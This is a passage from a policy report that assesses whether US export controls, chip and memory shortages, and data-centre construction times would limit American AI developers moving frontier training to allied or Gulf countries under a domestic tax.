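| United Arab Emirates | No licence if approved (G42, for example); otherwise unclear | No licence if approved (Amazon, OpenAI and xAI, for example); otherwise unclear |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman | Licence | Licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand | Licence | No licence, subject to reporting |
| China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Licence | Licence |

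The entries for India and Saudi Arabia depend on the country groups. India has been in A:5 since 2018 and is in none of the three D groups. When BIS adopted the test in 2023, Saudi Arabia and the four Gulf states listed with it were in D:4 and in neither of the two A groups. BIS doesn't appear to have moved them since.

Saudi Arabia is the most important case in which American ownership doesn't remove the need for a licence. The requirement depends on the destination, and the November exemption for American companies covers only the five newly added countries. An American company that wanted to train in Riyadh would have to apply for a licence, just as a Saudi company would. According to Morgan Lewis, when the administration announced an authorisation for certain Middle Eastern countries, it said any licences would come with "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

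If waiting for a Saudi licence delayed a site by six months, the Carnegie Endowment's model implies that a levy on revenue at home would have to be about two percentage points higher to make moving worthwhile. A developer could avoid this delay by applying while the building was still under construction.

BIS says it added the five new countries because they present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up with another user or in another country. Before November, shipments to them needed a licence only if the recipient had a parent company in an embargoed country. Singapore is on the new list even though it belongs to A:6. The requirement took effect when BIS published the rule, with a 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way. Johnson reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get a licence, but the rule gives that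 period to data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

No one may export advanced AI chips to China without a licence, but the licensing policy is less strict than it was. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review.

### The UAE's exemption

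Until July 10, 2026, the UAE was in the same position as Saudi Arabia. On that date BIS moved it into group A:5 and took it out of D:3 and D:4, as Varghese explains in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*. D:3 concerns chemical and biological weapons and is not part of the test for chips. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* that the Emirati government and approved companies can now receive AI chips and servers without a licence.

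The approved Emirati companies include G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42 and the investment company MGX. The approved American companies, along with their subsidiaries in the UAE, include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42, the builder of the planned Abu Dhabi campus, and OpenAI, one of its intended users, are therefore already exempt. Neither Freifeld nor Varghese mentions Anthropic, but both give only examples, so it may also be approved. Even if it isn't, it could rent chips from Amazon or Google.

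The November rule seems to leave the exemption in place. The UAE isn't one of the five added countries, BIS's summary of the rule doesn't mention it, and BIS still listed the July easing on its home page on December 5.

The rules for companies that BIS hasn't approved are less clear. Under the restored test, no company in the UAE should need a licence because of the destination, since the country is now in A:5 and out of D:4. But then the list of approved companies would have no purpose. The list may have been an exemption from the worldwide requirement, which was still in the regulations in July although BIS wasn't enforcing it. If so, the repeal in November removed the requirement for unapproved companies too. Alternatively, BIS may have written a separate requirement for unapproved companies in the UAE, which would still apply. A company that isn't on the list would be unwise to ship chips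 there without asking BIS first.

This uncertainty matters little to the largest American developers, because most of them are on the list. A change of policy is a greater risk to them. The Commerce Department justified the exemption by citing the military partnership between the United States and the UAE, and the UAE's promise to prevent diversion. Freifeld connects the exemption with the UAE's growing role in Washington's strategy toward Iran. A later US government could return the UAE to its old groups if either country's policy changed.

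### How far the rules restrict American developers

BIS says the November restrictions will make it harder for companies headquartered in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, presented the rule as a blow to the Chinese Communist Party in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). In its press release, BIS (2026) adds that the United States wants other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. An American company that moved its training to Brazil to avoid a tax would not be doing what these rules aim to prevent, and it would be using American chips commercially abroad, which the government says it favours.

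The rule's exemption for American companies has limits. BIS exempts chips "destined to" companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in the United States. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American companies that are the ultimate consignee (the party that finally takes delivery) or the end user. If Microsoft buys chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, it is both, so nobody needs a licence. OpenAI could then train there as Microsoft's tenant. OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their computing from cloud companies, so they would benefit mostly through their suppliers' exemptions.

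The case is less clear if a Malaysian company buys the chips to rent them to OpenAI. The Malaysian company takes delivery and runs the machines, so OpenAI may not count as the end user. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* recounts that BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, which suggests that OpenAI, as a tenant, doesn't receive the chips and so isn't their end user. If so, the Malaysian company would need a licence for new chips even though its customer is American.

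OpenAI also benefits from this reasoning if the chips are already in Malaysia. Renting them involves no export or transfer, so it requires no licence. The November rule limits remote access only for customers tied to Macau or the embargoed countries. Renting existing capacity is therefore both the quickest way to move training abroad and the one these rules restrict least.

They do little more to prevent an American company from sending hardware abroad. The company can use the exemption to redirect new chips from Taiwan to its own site in Thailand, or to move servers there from a data centre in Texas, since the rule exempts exports from the United States as well as re-exports. In either case, the exporter has to report the shipment. BIS has posted reporting instructions, which it warns may change.

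New chips for a foreign data centre need a licence if the site supplies large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, even when an American company owns the building. An American developer can avoid this by choosing another site or by renting from a landlord willing to give up its Chinese customers.

### The checks on large data centres

BIS expects sellers to investigate their customers even when no licence is required. Its May 2025 guidance, which Morgan Lewis summarises, advises them to look more closely at data centres of 10 megawatts or more, because sites of that size could train AI models for Chinese companies. Frontier training now needs more than 100 megawatts, so every foreign site suitable for it is far above the 10-megawatt threshold.

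The guidance also lists warning signs:

- The seller can't find out where the chips will be installed.
- The customer won't disclose where its parent company has its headquarters.
- The data centre can't show that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips.
- A cloud company can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

A seller can't safely ignore these signs. Under US export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and in July 2025 an exporter paid $140 million in a settlement with BIS partly because it had reason to know of violations. General Prohibition 10 also forbids companies to finance, store, service or use an item they know was exported illegally. A developer that knowingly trained on smuggled chips could therefore break US law even if it hadn't bought or moved them.

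Google and Amazon should have little trouble satisfying a cautious seller, because they know who owns them, where their chips go and how much power their buildings have. A young cloud company in Jakarta with foreign investors and customers across Asia would find it much harder, and it also needs a licence.

### The developers that the rules do restrict

In the five countries, the rules leave American companies almost free to expand but hold back local ones. This affects the kind of leakage in which no company moves and an untaxed rival grows instead. If a US tax made American models more expensive, a Brazilian developer might want to buy more chips and win some of the American developers' customers. It would now need a licence to buy them, unless it rented capacity from an American cloud company instead. A Japanese, French or Indian rival would not need a licence and could buy as many chips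 as were available on the market.

A tax based on where training happens also covers foreign companies, such as a French developer that rents chips in Texas. That developer could move its training home to France without a licence, but it would need one to install its own chips in Singapore. The controls would steer it towards allied countries. They steer an American developer less, because it can take its own chips to Singapore or Brazil without a licence, though it would need one for Saudi Arabia.

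Current chip export law is also unlikely to limit a move to the UAE, Brazil or Mexico, the three places that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation named as already attracting data centres. An American developer on the approved list needs no licence for the UAE and can use the reporting exemption in Brazil. Mexico is in none of the three D groups.

That law could change quickly. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting their exports to the United States, requiring new licences for chips or downgrading their status in the control system. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and may revise it afterwards. A data centre takes years to build and needs new chips every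 few years, so a company that chose Malaysia today because of the exemption would need the exemption to last until its second generation of chips is due.

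## Do packaging and memory shortages stop training from moving?

Large American developers can send chips to most allied countries without a licence, so the next possible obstacle is getting the chips. In 2026, chip and memory makers can't meet the demand for AI hardware, and the two largest memory makers expect supply to stay tight through at least 2028. The shortage makes it very hard for a new company in an untaxed country to build frontier capacity. It is a much smaller problem for Google or Microsoft, which already have chips on order and can send them to a different country.

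### How an AI chip is assembled

What buyers call an AI chip, or accelerator, is several pieces of silicon joined in one package. At least one is a processor die, also called a logic die, which does the arithmetic. The others are mostly memory. Making the package takes four main steps:

1. TSMC prints the processor's circuits onto a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across, then tests the wafer and cuts it into dozens of dies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts the share of working dies at 50% to 85%, with larger dies failing more often.
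2. A memory maker stacks layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on a base die that controls them. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias run through the layers and connect them, as SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* explains. The finished stack is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and usually has eight or twelve layers of DRAM.
3. TSMC places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. It then mounts the interposer on a substrate, which connects the package to a circuit board. This is the CoWoS process, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.
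4. Technicians test the finished package, and it goes on to the companies that build servers.

The H100 has six memory stacks around its processor, though IAPS notes that only five work in the most common versions. The interposer is necessary because an AI processor needs a very large number of short connections to its memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging can't fit enough of these connections, so a designer without access to CoWoS or a similar process can't use an older process instead.

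Packaging failures, which also waste the attached processor and memory, are now rare. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reports that more than 98% of packages came out working in May. Reducing waste would therefore add few chips, so TSMC can package many more only by building more lines.

Memory has become the most expensive part of the chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, of which $31.5 billion went on HBM, $8.3 billion on packaging and $7 billion on processor wafers. One reason is that each new Nvidia chip has carried more memory than the one before:

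| Nvidia chip | HBM per chip |
|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB |
| H200 | 141 GB |
| B200 | 192 GB |
| B300 | 288 GB |

One B300 uses as much memory as three and a half H100s. The B300 is much more powerful, so each one still provides more computing, but memory makers have to increase their output quickly just to keep the number of chips from falling.

### Who makes the parts, and who gets them

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures are analysts' estimates, and those for later years are plans or market talk. Epoch AI collected estimates for the end of each year up to 2026. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a newsletter item based on a Taiwanese news report, gives a higher figure for 2026 and a target for 2028. The 2027 figure comes from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

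| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |
| During 2027 | at least 200,000 | Chen |
| By 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

The two figures for 2026 imply very different growth rates, about 43% in a year at the midpoint of one range and about 86% at the midpoint of the other.

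SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (EconoTimes, *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*, 2026; shares total 101% because of rounding). These shares are changing fast. One quarter earlier, SK hynix had 58% and Samsung only 21%. The investment firm Bernstein thinks Samsung moved ahead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against SK hynix's $7.6 billion (권, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*, 2026). Bernstein estimated these figures from South Korean export records by region, so it is uncertain which company led.

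If Micron kept its 18% share, the Bernstein figures imply a world HBM market of about $20 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI estimated $9.5 billion for the same quarter of 2025, so the market roughly doubled. The research firm Counterpoint also found that HBM revenue nearly doubled, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Some of that growth may have come from higher prices, so the amount of memory may have grown by less.

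A few chip designers take almost all of this supply. Epoch AI's estimates by designer stop at the end of 2025:

| Designer | Share of CoWoS packaging, 2025 | Share of HBM by value, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 59% | 69% |
| Google | 13% | 8% |
| AMD | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon | about 7% | 6% |
| All others, or unused | about 13% | about 10% |

Amazon's packaging share is the group's total of 87% minus the shares of the other three companies. That total is a little below the "over 90%" in Epoch AI's separate analysis of the same four companies, which measured capacity over a slightly earlier period.

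Google and Amazon may well have a larger share in 2026. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Amazon's chip unit has recently obtained more capacity on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which is used to make many of the newest AI chips. Both companies design chips mainly for their own data centres, so they can decide where the chips go without Nvidia's involvement.

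### Why the makers can't quickly produce more

TSMC can add packaging lines faster than memory makers can add memory. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, Chen reports, and TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity during 2025. Capacity is still short, and in July TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Other packaging companies are expanding to take some of the work, and Intel has a competing process called EMIB.

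Memory output takes longer to expand because a large increase requires new factories. SK hynix expects its newest plant, in Cheongju, to reach full capacity by the end of 2026 (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). 凤凰网 reports that Counterpoint expects most of the big new memory factories won't start producing until 2028.

New factories will also add less memory than their size suggests. On Samsung's October results call, managers said that coming generations of HBM need larger dies and more layers of metal wiring (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). Fewer large dies fit on each wafer.

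HBM also competes with ordinary memory for factory capacity. Data centres now need additional conventional processors to run AI agents, and these processors use ordinary DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from DDR, the usual memory for servers and PCs, was up 500% on a year earlier, while the total amount of DRAM shipped rose only about 4%, according to 凤凰网. Almost all of the revenue increase came from higher prices. When SK hynix had trouble getting customers to approve its newest HBM earlier in the year, it switched some capacity to ordinary DRAM, according to an analysis by the research firm TrendForce cited by 권. 박 reports that SK hynix told investors its 2027 HBM prices would narrow the profitability gap between the two, which suggests that ordinary memory is currently more profitable.

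To speed up expansion, large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and the lithography machines to equip them, according to Epoch AI. SK hynix remains wary of overbuilding. It plans to build the shells of its new factories early but open the production areas in stages and install equipment as demand requires (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*).

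### Memory is probably the tightest input

The main shortage has already shifted once, from packaging to memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four big chip designers used 98% or 99% of CoWoS packaging capacity around the start of 2025, then 83% to 86% for the rest of the year as TSMC expanded that capacity. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. The 97% figure depends heavily on assumptions about how much memory Nvidia had in stock, but there is little doubt that the share rose.

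Packaging, memory and processor wafers are all in short supply in 2026. Chen reports that TSMC was short of packaging and of both its most advanced kinds of processor wafer in September. Processor wafers were less of a problem in 2025, when the four designers used only about a tenth of the supply and could outbid phone makers for more.

The best evidence that memory is still the tightest input comes from changes to the chips themselves. Some large customers are asking SK hynix for stacks of eight layers rather than twelve, and 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, mentions media reports that Nvidia is one of them. SK hynix explains this as a way to build more accelerators from the same amount of memory. If packaging were the tighter limit, using less memory in each chip would not get Nvidia any more chips, and it would have little reason to accept the weaker product. (Shorter stacks are probably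 also easier to make, so the change isn't conclusive.)

Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end differ by several years. Epoch AI wrote in May that it should continue through 2027. Samsung expects supply to be tight in 2028 as well. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). Both companies were speaking to investors and have an interest in convincing them that demand will last. A fall in AI spending would end the shortage sooner, but without one, 2028 seems the earliest plausible date for much relief.

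TSMC is on a similar schedule for processor wafers. Its second Arizona factory should begin production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). Even so, according to Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026), Wei said in October that customers kept raising their orders and that he couldn't tell whether the gap between demand and supply would widen or narrow.

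### A fixed number of chips can still move

The shortage limits how many AI chips TSMC can finish, but doesn't directly affect where buyers install them. The same chip works in Ohio and Norway, and choosing one location over the other doesn't change the supply of memory.

The shortage does change how a tax affects total chip output. In an ordinary market, a tax that led American developers to order fewer chips would also lead factories to make fewer. In a shortage, factories make as many as before, and other buyers take the chips that American developers no longer order. SK hynix says customers are asking for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply.

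Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tax leads American developers to give up 100 units of computing that they would have used for frontier training. Other buyers take all 100:

- 60 go to American companies for answering users' questions, which a tax on training doesn't cover.
- 25 go to foreign companies for the same purpose.
- 15 go to foreign developers for frontier training.

The leakage rate is 15%, so the world does 85 units less frontier training, even though the number of chips hasn't changed. If foreign frontier developers had been at the front of the queue and had taken all 100 units, the rate would have been 100%.

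A shortage also makes it harder for the leakage rate to exceed 100%, because a developer that saved money by moving could get extra chips only by outbidding other buyers.

### The buyers with contracts

Most of the companies that get scarce supplies first are American. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon.

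Buyers now also sign long-term contracts with memory makers. SK hynix has signed 14, including with the main global cloud companies, and they cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. They usually run for five years, with an agreed price range and deposits that commit customers to buying. 董 reports that SK hynix says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, counting orders still under negotiation. Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027. It has long-term memory contracts with ten large customers, is negotiating with ten more, and wants such contracts to cover 60% to 70% of its capacity in 2030.

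The companies describe these contracts as setting volumes, prices and deposits, and mention no requirement to use the memory in a data centre in a particular country. A hyperscaler that installed its chips in Norway instead of Ohio would therefore keep its place in the queue for memory.

A new company would find it much harder to get chips. If a developer in an untaxed country wanted to design its own chip to win customers from taxed American rivals, it would need processor wafers and packaging from TSMC, and HBM from one of three companies, two of which have already sold next year's supply. Samsung says it lacks the capacity to fill even the additional orders its existing customers want to place. Established chip designers are having trouble too. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) describes some in its headline as having "orders but no supply".

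The amount left over for newcomers is small. In the last quarter of 2025, the four big designers used all but about 3% of an HBM market worth $11.2 billion, going by Epoch AI's central estimates. That leaves roughly $340 million of memory for every other designer in the world, some of it already in use by companies that Epoch AI doesn't track. (The remainder could also be an error in the estimate.)

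Buying finished chips from Nvidia is more realistic for the newcomer, because Nvidia already has the memory and packaging and can choose which customers to serve first. A government-backed company that paid in advance might get a large order filled. But Nvidia would have to take those chips from customers who buy every year, or make the newcomer wait. If it can't buy chips, the newcomer can rent them, most likely from a hyperscaler.

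The shortage therefore reduces one kind of leakage, the growth of new rivals in untaxed countries. It does little to limit the growth of foreign companies that already have supply agreements, and they may pick up whatever chips a tax frees. The protection against new rivals is also temporary. If Congress passed a tax in 2027, it might take effect only shortly before the new memory factories open.

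### How quickly redirected deliveries could change the map

How much computing the owners could shift in a year by redirecting new deliveries depends on how fast sales are growing.

Suppose yearly sales of computing power grow by a factor of *g*, and call this year's sales *S*. Last year's sales were *S*/*g*, the previous year's were *S*/*g*², and so on. Adding up all the years gives:

total ever sold = *S* ÷ (1 − 1/*g*)

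This year's share of the total is therefore 1 − 1/*g*. New computing power has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the share is 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%. Sales grew faster in 2023, about six-fold according to Epoch AI, but this barely changes the result because so little of today's capacity dates from before then. The growth of the total stock in the past year implies a similar share, 62%.

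The import data show what this could mean for the map. The United States has about 72% of all AI computing power and received 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026. If the next year's deliveries made up 60% of the new total and were split the same way, the American share would be:

(40% × 72%) + (60% × 78%) ≈ 76%

Now suppose the owners sent some of the American deliveries abroad instead.

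| Share of American deliveries redirected | US share of world capacity a year later |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| A quarter | 64% |
| Half | 52% |

Redirecting a quarter would put an extra 12% of the world's capacity abroad. If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents now, it would have about 100 million in a year, and about 12 million of those would be redirected. That is more than all countries other than the United States and China have today, which is 7 or 8 million combined.

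### What would slow this down

Slower growth in sales would reduce the effect. If sales had always doubled each year, the latest year would account for 50% of the total, and if they had always grown 1.5-fold, for 33%. But after years of fast growth, a slowdown would lower the share more gradually than the formula suggests. If growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold next year, that year's sales would still make up 47% of the total. If sales did not grow at all that year, the figure would be 37.5%.

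Epoch AI found signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The memory shortage could also slow growth in 2027, which would leave owners with fewer new chips to redirect.

Leaving out retired chips raises the latest year's share of capacity only slightly, to about 62%, because with sales growing 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of all capacity ever sold. Retirement also makes sending new chips abroad less attractive, because some are meant to replace old ones in American buildings that already have power and cooling. If the owner sends those replacements abroad, it has to keep running outdated chips at home or leave part of the building empty.

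Contracts with tenants are a bigger obstacle. A cloud company that has promised a customer capacity at a particular site can't send the chips elsewhere without the customer's consent. OpenAI might readily agree if it were trying to avoid the tax, but a bank that wants its AI service close to its offices probably wouldn't. Servers due in the next few weeks are also hard to redirect, since the manufacturer may already have built them for the power and cooling of one building.

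The foreign site must also have enough electricity to run the chips. Epoch AI points out that chips otherwise sit in warehouses, and a site with enough power for frontier training takes years to build.

Some invented numbers show how much these obstacles might matter together. Of the 60% of capacity that is new, 78% would normally go to the United States. Suppose contracts leave owners free to redirect half of that, and foreign sites are ready for a third of what they could redirect:

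60% × 78% × 1/2 × 1/3 ≈ 8%

This is still about 8 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 100 million. Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at roughly 700,000, so the redirected chips would fill eleven sites of that size. However, they would be of little use for frontier training if they were spread over a hundred small data centres instead of concentrated in a few large blocks.

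The shortage makes waiting for a site expensive, because scarce chips can earn high rents immediately. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, even a three-month delay costs about as much as a permanent levy of 1% of revenue. A hyperscaler with a powered building ready abroad would avoid that cost, so it might redirect its chip deliveries there to escape a smaller tax.

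## Which allied or Gulf countries could host frontier training?

Most of the countries that can lawfully receive advanced chips have announced data centres big enough for frontier training, but very few of these sites are running. Europe, the Gulf, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea together could probably host about 7% of American developers' frontier training by the end of 2027 and about 30% by the end of 2029. The United Arab Emirates can build fastest, but the war with Iran that began in February 2026 has made it a riskier choice. Most of the capacity likely to open by 2029 is in Europe and other friendly countries outside the Gulf.

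### The size of a frontier site

In September 2026 the largest AI data centre in the world was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. It had 946 megawatts of IT power, which is the electricity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and ranked Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle above it, at 1,037 megawatts. By late November Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first again, at 1,246 megawatts. These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

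A host country has to catch up with sites that are still growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

The largest site Epoch AI has found outside the United States is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. It has 473 megawatts, 38% of Colossus 2's power capacity, and no site Epoch AI tracks in an allied or Gulf country is larger. Epoch AI may have missed some sites, since its database covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing and it says most of the sites in it are American.

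A smaller site can still train a large model, but it takes longer. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1,475,000 H100 chips. The first two buildings of the Emirati campus will have the power of about 253,000, so a run that took three months on all of Colossus 2 would take more than 17 months there. Those two buildings would still have been a leading site in 2025. Epoch AI puts the world record at 200,000 H100-equivalents in February of that year and 300,000 in June.

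### How long a new site takes

In the Carnegie Endowment's model of data-centre costs, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre takes about 22 months to go from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most other countries in the model take between two and three years. The estimates exclude the search for a site and the planning before approval, and a 100-megawatt site needs about another year after it starts operating to reach full capacity.

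If a US tax took effect in January 2027 and developers already had approved sites in every country, the first machines would start up in the UAE in November 2028, in Britain in November 2029, in South Korea in May 2030 and in Germany in July 2030. No site approved after the tax took effect could host training in the tax's first year. After three years, new projects in the UAE would have had time to expand, British ones would have barely started, and German and South Korean ones would still be under construction.

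The model's 100-megawatt site is less than a tenth the size of Colossus 2. Even if most costs grow in proportion to size, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue, waiting times may grow faster. A grid that can supply 100 megawatts in three years may need new power lines, or a new power station, before it can supply 1,000. On-site gas turbines work well for a few hundred megawatts but are much harder to rely on above that. A data centre planned in Northumberland, in northern England, for example, is due to open in 2030 and reach its full 720 megawatts in 2036, nine years in all. Epoch AI expected the first phase of the Emirati campus, about twice that size, to take two and a half years.

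Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate-to-high confidence in their American timeline and moderate-to-low confidence in the others. The Emirati estimate depends heavily on one project, the Abu Dhabi campus, which has roughly matched it so far. Builders began clearing the land in June 2025 and had finished the first two buildings by early December 2026. But a similar Emirati data centre in Ajman is more than a year late. Some American projects have taken much less than 24 months. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 megawatts running after 13 months.

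### How the countries rank

Before accounting for the war, the model ranks the UAE first and the United States second by the value of a site to its owner. Finland and Canada come next, and India is fifth. Germany is last of the ten countries.

The model also suggests roughly how large a tax would change the order. An American site that opened a year late would lose about 5.4% of its value and be worth less than one in Finland, Canada or India, so each of those countries is less than 5.4% behind. A permanent levy of about 3.2% of revenue in the United States would close a gap of 5.4%, and a smaller one would be enough for whichever country comes third.

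India may be more competitive than the model suggests. Its government has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data-centre operators, which the model leaves out because the conditions were not yet clear. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the holiday could save a 100-megawatt site more than $500 million, about as much as the site would gain by opening a year earlier, and that this could move India ahead of the United States. American companies might not keep all of the savings, because they would still owe US tax on their worldwide profits.

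### Allied sites and their grids

Announced projects are much larger than anything now running in these countries. The table combines the model's timelines with announcements collected in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. The British site and the American figures come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues and from Epoch AI.

| Country | Largest announced AI sites | Months from approval to first operation |
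|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3 GW | 24 |
| UAE | 5 GW, now likely to be split up | 22 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.5 GW and two of 1 GW | not modelled |
| Canada | 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW | 24–36 |
| Nordic countries | over 0.5 GW, in Norway | 24–36 (Finland) |
| France | at least 1 GW | 24–36 |
| United Kingdom | 0.7 GW | 34 |
| Germany | over 0.5 GW | 42 |
| India | 3 GW and two of 1 GW | 24–36 |
| Japan | several hundred MW | not modelled |
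| South Korea | 3 GW and 1 GW | 40 |

(A gigawatt, GW, is 1,000 megawatts. Announcements don't always specify whether they include power for cooling, which adds 20% to 50%.)

Canada looks like the strongest candidate among the allies for a very large site. It has two projects above a gigawatt and plenty of hydroelectric power, and it ranks close to the United States in the model. France is the strongest candidate in Europe. Europe 2031 forecasts that it will have 37% of the continent's AI capacity by 2031, or nearly 8 GW, with Norway and Germany at 9% each. The French government has cleared twelve data-centre sites for construction and identified four more beside power stations, where it promises an almost immediate connection.

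The Nordic countries have most of Europe's AI computing today, helped by cheap renewable power and cold air. Finland ranks high partly because it reviews permits in parallel, though it lacks transmission lines in places. Nordic sites are generally smaller than those planned in France or Canada, so a developer might need to link several with fast connections for one frontier run.

Getting a grid connection takes about three years in Scotland and can take more than five elsewhere in Britain. The government hopes its AI Growth Zones will cut some waits by up to five years. British industrial electricity prices are also about three times American ones. Based on the Carnegie model's figures, tripling an American site's electricity price would cost it about $880 million, equivalent to a levy of 5.2% of revenue.

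In Germany, Frankfurt's many data centres have used up the grid's spare capacity. New ones can wait up to seven years to connect, and some developers are reportedly turning to Belgium. In the Tokyo region the wait is more than five years. South Korea has announced 4 GW at two sites but has no publicly known major AI cluster in operation. More than half of its grid upgrades have run late in recent years, and one important transmission line is eight years behind schedule.

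India's projects are larger still, and construction there is cheap, but getting power to them may be slow. Transmission lines between states typically take 30 to 36 months to build, and land disputes can add years. The American company Colt began operating a 100-megawatt data centre in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

The European Union plans up to five "Gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. More than a year after the announcement, none was under construction. Even if they open, each would have perhaps a sixth of the computing power Colossus 2 has now.

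Estimates of Europe's operating AI capacity differ. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appeared to have less computing power than New Carlisle. Europe 2031 counts every AI site of 10 megawatts or more and expects a total of about 2 GW by the end of 2026, roughly twice New Carlisle's power. The difference probably comes mainly from the small sites, which are of little use for a frontier run.

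### The Emirati campus

The UAE has the foreign site most likely to host American frontier training soon. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, with a 1 GW first phase. G42 leads the consortium building it. The first phase, Stargate UAE, costs about $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners.

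Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* names G42 as the likely owner of the chips. OpenAI is the intended user but may not get all of them for training. Oracle chairman Larry Ellison has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models, which would require computing power for inference.

Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that G42's subsidiary Khazna announced on December 8, 2026, that it had finished the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, and was starting to commission them. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is about to deliver the 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman.

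The other 800 megawatts will probably come later than Epoch's central forecast of January 2028. Epoch estimated that the fastest route was to start eight more buildings together in December 2025 and finish them in a year and a half, the time the first two took. But Khazna says it is only now mobilising for the next phase. If it starts all eight in January 2027 and builds at the same pace, they will be ready around July 2028. By then Fairwater should have more than twice as much power.

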